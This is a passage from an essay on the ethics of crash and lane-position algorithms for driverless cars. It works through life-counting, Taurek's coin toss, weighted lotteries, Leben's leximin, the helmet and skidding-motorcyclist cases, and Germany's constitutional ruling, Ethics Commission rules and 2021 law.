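Some participants imagined riding in the driverless car, so leaving the middle put them in more danger. They still shifted the car by 1.6 positions per unit, and the gap between 1.6 and 2.2 could easily be due to chance. This is surprising because people in earlier surveys wanted to buy cars that would protect them first. Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back to check that they had understood the risk, and 99 of 108 correctly said that the middle was safest for the car's own passenger. Most people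 in the main survey therefore probably accepted the extra risk knowingly, though it was tiny and imaginary. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with real money that participants would lose if their car crashed.

The averages show that numbers mattered to people, but not that anyone was counting lives. An average shift of nine positions could come from a few people moving the car a long way while many didn't move it at all.

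### The sum for an empty car

Suppose an empty driverless car is travelling between a car with five people and a car with only a driver, and hitting either car would kill everyone in it. How far counting lives would shift the driverless car depends on how quickly the danger falls with distance. Suppose it falls exponentially, so that each extra step away from a vehicle divides the chance of hitting it by the same factor.

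In the middle position, the chance of hitting each car is $p$. If the driverless car moves towards the lone driver until her chance of being hit is $m$ times as large, the full car's chance is divided by $m$. Expected deaths are then

$$D(m) = p\left(m + \frac{5}{m}\right)$$

The slope of this curve is $p(1 - 5/m^2)$, which is zero when $m = \sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. The life-counting rule therefore multiplies the lone driver's risk by 2.24 and divides the risk to each of the other five by the same number. The table sets $p$ at 10 in a billion and adds a position halfway between the two.

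| Per billion passes | Middle | Halfway | Fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the full car | 10 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Collisions with the lone driver | 10 | 15.0 | 22.4 |
| All collisions | 20 | 21.6 | 26.8 |
| Deaths | 60 | 48.4 | 44.7 |

Compared with the middle, the life-counting position reduces expected deaths by 25% but raises the chance of a collision by 34%. A fleet that drove this way would have more crashes on its record, and the federal crash reports, which don't include the number of people hurt, would not show the lives it had saved.

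With a passenger in the driverless car, six people would die in one collision and two in the other, so the best multiplier is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, and the car should move less than when it is empty. The survey answers differed in that direction, but the difference was too small to mean much. No one can tell whether participants moved the car as far as counting lives would require, because they saw the risks as red bars. Nine positions is the right distance for an empty car only if the risk doubled about every seven and a half positions.

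### What the lone driver can complain about

In a single pass, the lone driver's chance of death rises by 12 in a billion, which is small enough to be hard to resent. But the chance of death for each of the five people in the other car falls by less than 6 in a billion, so her added risk is more than twice the reduction for any one of them. The case for moving the car depends entirely on adding the five reductions together.

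The complaint is stronger if the same person is always alone. Someone who had ten such encounters a day for fifty years would have a 0.18% chance of dying in one of them if driverless cars kept to the middle. Under the life-counting rule, the chance would be 0.41% for someone who always drives alone and 0.08% for someone who always rides in the full car. Anyone who is the lone driver in more than 31% of these encounters faces a higher risk of death under the rule, even though the average risk falls by a quarter.

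Lone drivers are also already at a disadvantage. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites an analysis of fatal American crashes by the safety researcher Leonard Evans. When a lone driver collides with a driver who has a passenger, the lone driver is 14% more likely to die, because the passenger's weight makes the other car heavier.

Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, holds that people who lose out when society takes risks are owed a reason. A person who nearly always drives alone can't be told that everyone stands to gain from the rule, because they don't. The remaining reason is that other people gain more in total. A utilitarian thinks that is a good enough reason, and many other people might agree when the difference is 12 in a billion. It is much less persuasive when someone faces that difference throughout their life because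 they live alone.

The halfway position raises the lone driver's risk by 50% instead of 124% and still achieves three quarters of the reduction in deaths. A planner with an equality term would similarly move the car back towards the middle. Moving the rest of the way towards the lone driver is a bad trade-off even for someone who cares mostly about total deaths, because the estimate of how many people are in each car will sometimes be wrong. Drivers would also be tempted to cheat, since every other car would give more room to a car that falsely broadcast five passengers.

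### Equal chances or better odds for the five

The philosopher John Taurek denied that the larger group has any special claim. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor sets out the central case from Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). There is one supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it, and five other people need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, giving each of the six an even chance.

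Most people think you may give the drug to David if he is your friend. Taurek argues that friendship is too slight to cancel a serious duty to five people, so there was no such duty. His second argument is about what is lost. If five vases are about to break, someone who values vases faces five losses. When five people are about to die, each stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. David's loss is as bad for him as any of theirs is for them. This argument applies however large the larger group is, and the philosopher John T. Sanders describes it as giving one person an even chance against ten billion.

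Derek Parfit replied in "Innumerate Ethics" (1978) that each person counts for one, which is why more people count for more. This reply needs a further step, since someone who tosses a coin also treats everybody equally. Parfit's side gets most of its support from the case of the ten billion. Very few people could toss a coin in that case, and anyone who wouldn't already accepts that numbers can matter. The argument from friendship has little bearing on a driverless car passing six strangers.

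On the road, Taurek's view would keep the car in the middle, where both sides face the same risk without a coin toss. This leads to far fewer extra deaths than the coin toss does in the drug case. Tossing a coin for the drug means three expected deaths, compared with one if the five are saved. Staying in the middle means 60 expected deaths per billion passes, compared with about 45 if the car's position is chosen by counting lives. Someone who finds Taurek's coin toss outrageous could still accept those extra deaths, or some of them, for the sake of equal risk in traffic.

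Taurek also allowed for rules that people adopt in advance. The notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* single out his example of an island whose inhabitants bought a rescue boat together and have a policy for using it. If the policy is to rescue the larger group, the captain should follow it because the islanders agreed to it. Roads are a little like the boat, since everyone pays for them and somebody has to make the rules before anyone crashes. But the islanders had a reason to agree to their policy because they didn't know which side of the island they would be on, and people who always drive alone don't have that reason.

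A weighted lottery falls between flipping a coin and counting lives. In the drug case, each of the six people would get one ticket. David would get the drug if his ticket were drawn, a one in six chance, and otherwise it would go to the five. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, considers this the least popular of the three standard answers to Taurek, and defends it against the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Iwao Hirose. According to Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, the method balances comparative fairness, which concerns how people with equal claims fare against each other, with absolute fairness, which concerns how far their claims are met. The lottery therefore gives the larger group a better chance without guaranteeing that it will be saved.

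At the life-counting lane position in the table, 22.4 of the 26.8 collisions, or five in six, involve the lone driver. If a collision happens, she therefore has a one in six chance of avoiding it, and the five people in the full car have a five in six chance. A weighted lottery would give the same odds, and this holds for any number of passengers if risk falls exponentially with distance. So someone who objects to life-counting in the drug case because it gives David no chance can consistently accept it for choosing a lane position. The comparison isn't perfect, because somebody is certain to die in the drug case, whereas moving the car off centre also makes a crash more likely.

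A car that keeps a little further from one side would also produce odds similar to a lottery's without an explicit draw. In the experiments in *Rituals of Reason* (2025), people chose how to allocate a reward to half of their group. They tended to dislike using an open lottery, even though the alternative was just as unpredictable and gave the same odds. They would presumably dislike it even more if a car drew a random number to decide whom to hit.

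Tobey Scharding, a business ethicist, has proposed an algorithm for crash dilemmas called "recognize everyone's interests". Scharding argues that killing a smaller group to spare a larger one solely because of the numbers disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. The algorithm would probably kill fewer people, but never solely because they are fewer. If a car had to hit either the lone driver or the five, a draw with one ticket per person would have this effect.

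Scharding's criticism of life-counting is a good one when the car must hit one of two vehicles. The car hits the emptier vehicle whether it holds one person or four, so the interests of the people inside don't affect the decision. The criticism is much weaker for lane position, where only the lone driver's interest keeps the car from moving right up against her, and the car would give her more room if she had a passenger.

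### Raising the lowest chance of survival

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, rejects adding up harms across people. His planner would assign each person a number for their risk of harm in each possible collision. Hitting a car with three occupants would produce three numbers for them and one for each person in the driverless car. The planner would then choose the path on which the highest risk to any one person is lowest.

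Like the Munich team's worst-off term, the rule comes from Rawls. Leben thinks self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing who they would be, would insist on protecting whoever is worst off. If two options are equally bad for the worst-off person, the rule compares the next worst-off, and so on. Philosophers call this version *leximin*.

For the lone driver, leximin keeps the car in the middle, because any move away from it raises somebody's risk above 10 in a billion. Leben predicts that adding up harm would lead to fewer collisions, while his own rule might lead to fewer fatal ones. In this example every collision is fatal, and his rule leads to fewer collisions but more deaths.

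If the car must hit either the lone driver or the five, and being hit means certain death, leximin gives the opposite result and sends the car into the lone driver. The worst-off person has no chance of survival either way, so the car compares the second worst-off, who dies if it hits the five and lives if it hits the lone driver.

A slight change in the figures reverses this. Suppose each of the five would have a 10% chance of surviving a collision and the lone driver a 9% chance. The lowest chance of survival is now 9% if the car hits the lone driver and 10% if it hits the five, so it hits the five. Expected deaths rise from 0.91 to 4.5 because of a one-percentage-point difference that no car could estimate reliably.

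Keeling attacks the rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). One argument is that everybody wants to survive, whoever they turn out to be, but a chance of survival is a gamble, so people behind Rawls's veil would be choosing between gambles. Keeling then relies on a standard axiom of rational choice, the Archimedean property. If someone prefers C to B and B to A, they should also prefer a gamble that gives A with some sufficiently small chance, and C otherwise, to having B for certain. A rule based only on the worst case breaks this axiom, because A remains the worst case however small its chance.

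In the example with five people and one, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a 25% chance of survival if the car hit the five, and an 85% chance if it hit the lone driver. A self-interested person seems unlikely to choose the 25%. Leben could fix this case by treating nearly equal chances as ties, but the designer would then have to decide how close two chances must be to count as a tie.

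The next table shows what each of these views implies in each case. In the last column, the car has to hit one of two vehicles, and everyone in the vehicle it hits will die.

| View | Position on the road | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Life-counting, Parfit | Closer to the lone driver | Hit the lone driver |
| Taurek | Middle | Toss a coin |
| Weighted lottery | Closer to the lone driver | Hit the lone driver with a chance of five in six |
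| Leben | Middle | Hit the lone driver |
| Scharding | Probably closer to the lone driver | Probably hit the lone driver, but not on numbers alone |

Four of the five views lean towards the larger group in the forced choice. They are more evenly split on ordinary driving, where the stakes in each case are far smaller and the lone driver's objection is strongest.

### The rider with a helmet

Goodall's 2014 paper describes a case, also discussed by the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which the number of people hit is the same either way. A car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises expected harm would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. For the same reason, it would hit the better-protected vehicle in Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's example. Goodall thinks many people would find this unfair, because the car would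 target people who paid for safety to spare those who didn't.

Jesse Kirkpatrick, who rides a motorcycle, worries in Zócalo Public Square that a rider who knew about the rule might ride without a helmet. Helmets reduce deaths by 22% to 42%, according to the American road-safety regulator.

Leben answers both complaints. He calls the practical one "just silly", because forced choices are so rare that a helmet will always save more riders than it endangers. The arithmetic supports him on forced choices. A helmet would do more harm than good only if being a target added at least 28% to the number of crashes a rider has, or 72% if the helmet is a good one, and forced choices won't add anywhere near that many.

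Leben's answer on fairness is weaker. He says that the car isn't targeting anybody, since its aim is to protect the worst-off person and the helmeted rider happens to be in the way. But the helmet is still the reason this rider is in hospital and the other one isn't, even if nobody programmed the car to punish helmets. Leben adds that a rule people would choose without knowing who they were is fair by definition, but that won't persuade anyone who doubts that people would choose this one.

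Now suppose, again as an illustration, that the car can pass between the two riders without being forced to hit either. A collision kills half of the riders without helmets and a third of those with them, and risk falls exponentially with distance as before. If the car stays in the middle, there are 10 collisions per billion passes on each side, which kill 5 riders without helmets and 3.3 with them. To minimise deaths, the car should move towards the rider with the helmet until 4.1 of each die per billion passes.

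The total falls by 2%, from 8.3 to 8.2, but the helmeted rider loses all of her advantage over the other rider. She is still better off wearing the helmet, but in these encounters it now reduces her risk by 18% instead of a third. Leben's word "silly" is too dismissive here, because cars pass motorcyclists every day.

Changing how the car combines the risks doesn't help. Leben's rule picks the same position as the life count, because it minimizes the higher of the two risks. A rule that gives both riders an equal chance of survival, which is how Taurek described the point of the coin toss, also picks that position. Lawlor extends the discussion to choices between people whose chances of survival differ, and argues that numbers and equal chances both matter but neither always decides. In the helmet case, both considerations favor the same position, and most people would say it is the wrong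 one.

### If riders never found out

A utilitarian can include the incentive to stop wearing helmets in the calculation, as with reckless pedestrians and lost sales. Suppose that half of all riders wear helmets and that every motorcycle crash happens in a pass like the one above. Steering towards helmeted riders would then save 2% of the riders who die, but the saving would disappear if one helmet wearer in ten stopped wearing one. If only one crash in a hundred happens that way, the saving would disappear if one wearer in a thousand stopped. Because the possible gain is so much smaller than the possible loss, a utilitarian regulator should tell carmakers to leave helmets out of the car's decision.

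But this answer makes the unfairness depend on riders knowing about the rule. If they never learned of it, nobody would stop wearing a helmet, the 2% would be pure gain, and the utilitarian would have to recommend the rule. The rule could plausibly be kept secret. Goodall points out that a carmaker could hide a preference for its own customers in a neural network, and only years of crash statistics would reveal it. A preference for hitting helmeted riders would be just as hard to find.

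The helmeted rider would have the same complaint as before, and she would also have been deceived. Spiekermann thinks people who lose out are owed a reason, but nobody could give her one, because the rule works only while people like her don't know about it. A utilitarian can say that secrets leak and that public trust is worth more than 2%, and both are probably true. But neither explains why the rule seems wrong even if we imagine the secret is safe.

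A better explanation is that some facts about people shouldn't affect how much danger a car puts them in, even if those facts predict who will survive. Goodall's figures from Evans include a worse example than the helmet. In a crash between a drunk driver and a sober one, the drunk driver is twice as likely to die, so a car that could tell them apart and was programmed to minimise deaths would steer towards the sober driver. It would also hit a man rather than a woman of the same age, and a driver of 20 rather than one of 70.

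Not every difference in protection raises this problem. Few people mind if a car leaves more room for a cyclist than for a van, even though the van's driver also paid for protection. The German participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a lone driver even though a collision would have killed either, but that difference may be due to chance. Krügel and Uhl offer a possible justification for it, that cyclists put other road users in less danger. This also distinguishes the van from the helmet, because a heavy vehicle protects the people inside it partly by putting whoever it hits in more danger, while a helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone. A planner could still add up expected harm but treat all motorcyclists as equally protected. On the figures above, this would lead to one extra death in fifty.

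## The skidding motorcyclist and the German ban on trading victims

In the helmet case, the car has to hit one of two riders, but Keeling describes a case in which it doesn't have to hit anybody. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, she will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into her, the impact will kill her but knock her off course, and the pedestrians will be unharmed. If there are five pedestrians, the life-counting rule requires the car to accelerate, because one person will die rather than five.

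### What the rider could object to

Keeling claims only that the car may brake. He thinks requiring the car to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding, but he doesn't argue that killing her would be wrong. Even this claim contradicts the life-counting rule, which doesn't allow the car to brake.

The objection that such rescues are too demanding applies better to a human driver than to a car, though. Deliberately running someone over is a dreadful thing to ask of a person, and few people would blame a driver who braked instead. A car feels no horror, and its engineers made the choice months earlier at their desks. If the burden on the driver were the only objection, driverless cars would be a good way to carry out these rescues without asking anyone to do the killing.

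The rider has a better objection. She may well survive if the car leaves her alone, and the car was no danger to her until it sped up. The pedestrians' complaint that the car failed to save them is weaker than her complaint that it killed her. The car also drove at her on purpose, because hitting her saves the crowd. A designer who wants to turn her complaint into a rule for cars has to decide which of these facts matter.

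### Duties not to harm and duties to aid

The philosopher Philippa Foot emphasised the difference between harming people and failing to help them. In her original trolley case, the trolley's driver makes the choice, and he kills somebody whatever he does. Since the duty not to kill five people is stronger than the duty not to kill one, he may steer towards the one. In her Transplant case, a surgeon could take one patient's organs to save five others. If he does nothing, he fails to aid five people but kills nobody, and Foot thought it better to let five die than to kill one.

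The car faces the same choice as the surgeon. It can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate and kill the rider. Foot's view implies that it should brake.

On Foot's view, the answer is different if the car itself is about to run into the crowd. Like the trolley driver, it may then steer towards one person to avoid killing five. Her distinction therefore allows counting lives in most of the dilemmas that researchers have put to the public, because in those the car is the danger. It rules out only killing someone to save others from a danger that comes from somewhere else.

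Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged the distinction with the case of a bystander who can pull a switch to divert the trolley. The bystander would kill nobody by doing nothing, so on Foot's view he should not pull the switch, but Thomson thought he was allowed to. She later gave up that judgement, as Hölzer (2025) notes in *Enter Technico*. Anyone who still thinks the bystander may pull the switch needs a reason other than this distinction to protect the motorcyclist.

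Foot's distinction also has a problem if the car caused the skid by cutting in front of the motorcycle. If the rider then hit the crowd, the car would arguably have killed those people, so the distinction would allow it to kill her to prevent that. She would lose her protection because the car had already wronged her. Similarly, a surgeon who had poisoned the five patients would be choosing between killing five and killing one, but few people think he could take a sixth person's organs to save them.

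### Killing as a means

The poisoner's plan seems wrong because of how he would save the five. Frances Kamm, who has written extensively about these cases, treats method as the central issue. As Nyholm (2023) explains in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Kamm asks why some people, using certain methods, may kill a smaller number to save a larger one, while others using different methods may not.

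Kamm's answer is the Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it permits a death that results from the rescue itself or from the threat turning away, but not a death that is the means of rescue or a side effect of an earlier step that brings the rescue about. The turn that takes the five out of the trolley's path also kills the one. In Transplant, the rescue depends on the surgeon first killing the patient.

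In the motorcyclist case, the impact kills the rider and saves the crowd by pushing the motorcycle aside, so the principle forbids it. If the motorcycle had no rider and the car could knock it away from the crowd and towards one bystander, the principle would allow that, just as it allows turning the trolley, although this rescue would also kill one person and save five.

It still isn't quite right to say that the car uses the rider. The surgeon needs the patient to save the five, but the car gains nothing from the rider being there, because the crowd would never have been in danger if she had stayed at home.

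In a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book on regulating these dilemmas, Hölzer describes a case of theirs that is closer to Transplant. An empty driverless car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to send a small driverless car into its path, killing the one passenger inside. Paulo and Kirchmair think this would be wrong, although they accept that the car may swerve to save a larger group. The passenger in the small car was no threat to anyone, so killing him seems worse than hitting the motorcyclist. Counting lives can't distinguish the two cases, because one person dies and five live in both.

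It may also matter why the motorcyclist is skidding. According to Nyholm, Kamm points out that everyone in the classic trolley cases is equally innocent, whereas people in traffic often create the danger they are in. Many people would think the rider should bear the danger instead of the crowd if she was racing through town at twice the speed limit, but not if she hit a patch of oil. A driverless car is unlikely to be able to detect the cause of the skid.

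### What utilitarians reply

One utilitarian reply is that these principles only rationalise an unreliable gut reaction. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, gives an argument for distrusting it. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but wrong to push a heavy man in front of it. The two cases don't seem to differ morally, and if they don't, one of these judgements must be mistaken.

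Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify both, but Königs doubts they will find one. A principle has to match people's reactions and also be plausible in itself. If people's reactions turned out to depend on the victims' hair colour, we should conclude that the reactions were faulty, not that hair colour mattered. Königs concludes that people designing rules for cars should give little weight to their intuitions about particular crashes and rely on more general judgements.

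This advice favours life-counting less than it may seem to. The feeling that a car should swerve to save five people is also an intuition about a particular crash. And the belief that killing is worse than failing to save is a general judgement that people also hold outside trolley cases. For example, few people think that someone who gives nothing to famine relief is as bad as a poisoner. Königs's argument is more damaging to intricate principles like Kamm's, which rest mainly on intuitions about particular cases.

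Another reply is that a utilitarian would forbid cars that ram people anyway, because they would destroy public trust. This reply works better here than in the helmet case, because a carmaker couldn't hide a video of its car accelerating into a person. Still, the extra danger to any one motorcyclist would be tiny. Most of the outrage would come from people who thought the act was wrong, so the utilitarian would be forbidding it largely because of a belief he considers mistaken.

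Utilitarians can also point out that the car may have misjudged the situation. Let $p$ be the chance that the skid would kill all $N$ people in the crowd, and $q$ the chance that hitting the rider would prevent it. If she is certain to die when the car hits her and certain to survive otherwise, hitting her reduces expected deaths only when

$$N p q > 1$$

If a car counts expected lives, uncertainty spares the rider only when the crowd is small. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the skid would kill five people, and a 30% chance that hitting the rider would prevent it. Hitting the rider would then save 0.75 expected lives but kill one person, so the car should brake. With a crowd of twenty and the same probabilities, it would save three expected lives, so the car should accelerate.

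Counting lives protects the motorcyclist even less if she is likely to die in the skid. Suppose she has a 60% chance of dying if the car brakes. Hitting her then adds only 0.4 expected deaths, so counting lives favours hitting her even with as few as five people in the crowd. Her complaint is not much weaker, though, because the car would take away her 40% chance of survival.

### Charging extra for killing

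A designer who is persuaded by the rider's complaint could still use the formula for expected utility, since Keeling allows the value of an outcome to depend on whether the car killed someone or let them die. The simplest way is to add a charge for each person the car kills:

$$u(x) = -\big(D(x) + k\,K(x)\big)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the number of people who die in outcome $x$, $K(x)$ is how many of them the car kills, and $k$ is the charge. If $k$ is zero, this is the life-counting rule.

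If the crowd has $N$ people and the outcomes are certain, braking has a cost of $N$ and accelerating has a cost of $1 + k$, so the car brakes whenever $k$ is greater than $N - 1$. A charge of 10 protects the rider when the crowd has five people but not when it has twelve, and no finite charge protects her however large the crowd is. An infinite charge would, but every journey carries some risk of killing someone, so every path would have an infinite cost and the planner couldn't choose between them.

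The charge makes no difference when the car would cause every death at stake. For example, when the car overtakes a cyclist with another car approaching, the charge multiplies the expected deaths on all three lines by $1 + k$, so the same line still has the lowest total. Like Foot's distinction, the charge matters only when some of the people at risk would die from another cause.

The designer also has to decide whose killings to penalize. If the software penalized killings by anyone, the rider's skid would count as killing five people, and the car would hit her after all. The penalty therefore has to cover only killings by the car itself. Suppose a carmaker instead penalized killings by any of its cars, and both the runaway car and the small car in Paulo and Kirchmair's case were its own. Its software would sacrifice the passenger so that the company killed one person instead of five. To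 avoid this, the software would have to treat each car as a separate agent, even though it was controlling both.

This formula still adds up deaths, but it doesn't give them equal weight as the life-counting rule does, under which two outcomes with the same number of deaths are equally bad. With a charge of 10, the rider's death weighs eleven times as much as a pedestrian's, so an outcome with five deaths can be better than one with a single death. A designer who uses this formula accepts that a car's own part in a death matters, which a utilitarian denies.

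Adding a charge for killing may still be a good way to build a planner, because it can handle small probabilities. Suppose the car could nudge the motorcycle aside, which would certainly save all five people but carry a 5% chance of killing the rider. A strict ban on killing gives no clear answer, since the car might kill nobody. If the charge is 10, killing the rider counts as 11 (the death plus the charge), so nudging has an expected harm of 0.55. Braking has an expected harm of 5, so the car should nudge. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but would find it much harder to agree on the size of the charge.

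### Passengers on a hijacked plane

Germany's rules for driverless cars set limits that are not numerical. Their legal background is a case about aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would prevent the attack. Counting lives would often favour shooting the plane down, because the passengers would probably die anyway.

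The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the law down for two reasons. The constitution didn't allow the federal government to use the armed forces in this way, and the state would be treating the passengers and crew as "mere objects", since "they are killed as a means to save others". This is a broader sense of "means" than the one that fits Transplant. A fighter pilot doesn't need the passengers and would much prefer an empty plane, just as the car would do better if nobody were on the motorcycle. The Court's reasoning therefore applies to the rider even though the car isn't exploiting her presence.

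The Court also rejected the argument that the passengers were "doomed anyway". The constitution protects a person's life however little of it is left, and officials on the ground can rarely be sure that the people on board will die. A pilots' association had told the Court that the hijackers' aims would usually remain speculation until the end. In 2003, an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without anyone shooting at the plane.

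An absolute ban on trading victims is hardest to accept if the motorcyclist is certain to die in the skid, because braking would then give her perhaps another second of life and kill five other people. The Court's practical point about uncertainty is a good one, since a car could seldom predict her death with certainty either, but the ruling doesn't depend on that point.

If only the attackers are on board, the Court allows the state to shoot the plane down, because they are responsible for the danger and could end it by giving up. Unlike the passengers, the motorcyclist is the source of the danger, but if she has slipped on oil, she didn't choose that danger and can't stop it as the attackers could.

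It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond the state. It limits what parliament may authorise but does not settle how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. A law requiring cars to ram innocent people would very probably be unconstitutional, but a law that left the choice to manufacturers would be harder to judge.

### "Offset victims against one another"

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Its 2017 report set out twenty rules, which are advice and not law. Under these rules, carmakers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, and a car should damage property or hurt animals if that prevents injury to people.

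Rule 9 forbids choosing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It continues: "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." The next sentence seems to allow much the same thing: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

The Commission's explanation depends on nobody knowing in advance who will be hurt. The Commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. The programming could be acceptable if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Taken literally, this condition would rule out almost every safety feature. Automatic braking, for example, does more for pedestrians than for lorry drivers. The Commission presumably means that everyone should gain, even if some gain more than others.

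Whether a driverless car puts someone at greater risk depends on what it is compared with. A car that moves towards a lone driver to protect a full car puts her in more danger than one that stays in the middle. But if it is much safer than a human driver, she may still be at less risk than she is today. The Commission doesn't specify which comparison to make.

Nyholm describes a 1996 example of Kamm's that shows how far the argument could go. A self-driving ambulance follows one of two programs. Under one, it always puts getting the patient to hospital first, even if that means hitting pedestrians, and under the other it never does. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a city of a million people 40 patients a year die on the way to hospital in ambulances that brake for pedestrians. If the ambulances don't brake, 30 patients die and the ambulances kill two pedestrians. If everyone is equally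 likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the program that puts patients first lowers each person's yearly risk of death from 40 in a million to 32. It therefore passes the Commission's test, even though it clearly offsets one victim against another.

The two sentences are compatible if designers may count injuries when they set speeds, passing distances and braking, but may not program a car to aim at one person to save others. Some of the Commission's other remarks support this reading. It considers any killing by an automated car a wrong, like a death caused by a faulty airbag, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to prevent the death. Airbag makers count lives when deciding whether to fit airbags, but they don't design them to choose a victim.

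The ban also may not cover cases where several people are already in immediate danger. The Commission thinks it may be reasonable in such cases to demand the option that kills the fewest people, but its members couldn't agree on this and asked for more research. Many of the dilemmas in the surveys might be cases of this kind, for example if a car whose brakes have failed is heading for a whole group and can steer to hit more of them or fewer.

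### Who is uninvolved?

Under the last sentence of rule 9, people who help create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This would forbid a car from mounting the pavement to save its passengers. But it is hard to tell who is involved, as Robinson, Smyth and colleagues show in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (2021). In their example, a human driver swerves into a driverless car's lane. The driverless car can hit that vehicle head-on, swerve into another oncoming vehicle, or steer towards a pedestrian on the pavement. They ask whether the pedestrian is involved from the start or only becomes involved once the car decides to swerve.

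Rule 9 supports conflicting answers in the motorcyclist case. The rider is involved in traffic and the crowd isn't, so one could argue that the car should protect the crowd from her. But killing her to do so would offset her life against theirs, which the rule forbids. Braking is easier to reconcile with the rule because it doesn't sacrifice the crowd, though it doesn't protect them either.

The Commission protects passengers for a different reason. In one example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and could avoid them by driving over a cliff. A human driver might choose to die for the children. But if a programmer makes that choice, the Commission argues, someone else has decided that the driver will die, and a state that required it would be acting paternalistically. It concludes that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their life for others, even if this is the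 only way to save them. Under the life-counting rule, the car would drive over the cliff if that reduced the expected number of deaths.

### What the 2021 law leaves out

Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The government's bill (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021) requires an accident-avoidance system with three features, which Hölzer also lists in describing the Act. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm ("Schadensvermeidung und Schadensreduzierung"). If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

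The wording contains neither the Commission's ban on offsetting victims nor its allowance for reducing injuries. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the third requirement doesn't forbid counting. A carmaker could argue that the first even demands it, since five deaths are more harm than one. But the constitution ranks above the Act, and the Court's reasoning about the hijacked plane would weigh against reading "harm reduction" as permission to kill an innocent person. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) rightly calls German law on dilemmas ambiguous.

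It is also unclear what counts as a personal characteristic. Age and gender obviously do. A helmet is something a rider puts on, so perhaps a car could consider it, though that would be unfair. Breaking traffic rules is conduct rather than a characteristic, so a planner like Munich's might be allowed to give less weight to people who caused the danger.

Under the bill, a remote supervisor can propose a manoeuvre to the car, but the car must refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger "am Verkehr teilnehmende oder unbeteiligte Personen" (people taking part in traffic or uninvolved people). In this phrase, the uninvolved are those outside traffic, such as Hübner and White's café customers. If rule 9 uses "uninvolved" in the same way, it gives no special protection to the driver in the next lane.

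### Deciding before the crash

Rule 8 of the Ethics Commission gives a reason for not programming these choices at all. A human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find that the driver wasn't to blame. Courts judge the circumstances of each case afterwards, and the Commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgements into general instructions beforehand.

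Paulo and colleagues explain the legal idea with an ancient example. Two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and the second pushes the first off to save himself. German law treats this as wrong but doesn't punish it, because it would be too much to ask the sailor to let himself drown. A programmer can't claim the same excuse, because the programmer isn't in danger and has plenty of time to think.

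They reach the opposite conclusion to the Commission's. They argue that programmers and lawmakers have time to think and should use it, and that lawmakers shouldn't let more people die merely to keep the law "blameless". They note that states have a duty under European human rights law to protect people from avoidable dangers. They think this duty might extend to crashes in which a car could save one person by killing another, when both would otherwise die. In their view, refusing to regulate has serious consequences because traffic, unlike shipwreck, is an everyday matter.

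Choices between victims are rare even though traffic is an everyday matter, so the ban probably does much less harm than they suggest. Their argument is persuasive for crashes in which everyone at risk would otherwise die, since a car that does nothing then saves nobody. It is less persuasive for the motorcyclist, who might live if the car brakes, because a state that had her killed to protect the crowd would be neglecting its duty to protect her.

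A separate worry, raised by von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, is that allowing algorithms to make life-and-death decisions could look like official approval of the idea that lives have unequal value. This applies to a car that prefers the young to the old, but less obviously to one that counts lives, since counting gives everyone the same weight. Even so, the one person whom the car sacrifices may not feel equally valued.

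Paulo and Kirchmair propose their own rules in a 2025 book. In Hölzer's summary, cars should reduce risk, put humans first, ignore personal characteristics, save the greatest number, respect traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. Two of these rules conflict in the motorcyclist case, because the car would have to accelerate to save the greatest number but brake to limit deliberate killing. Paulo and Kirchmair call risk reduction the overarching principle, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, because accelerating moves the risk from the crowd to the rider.

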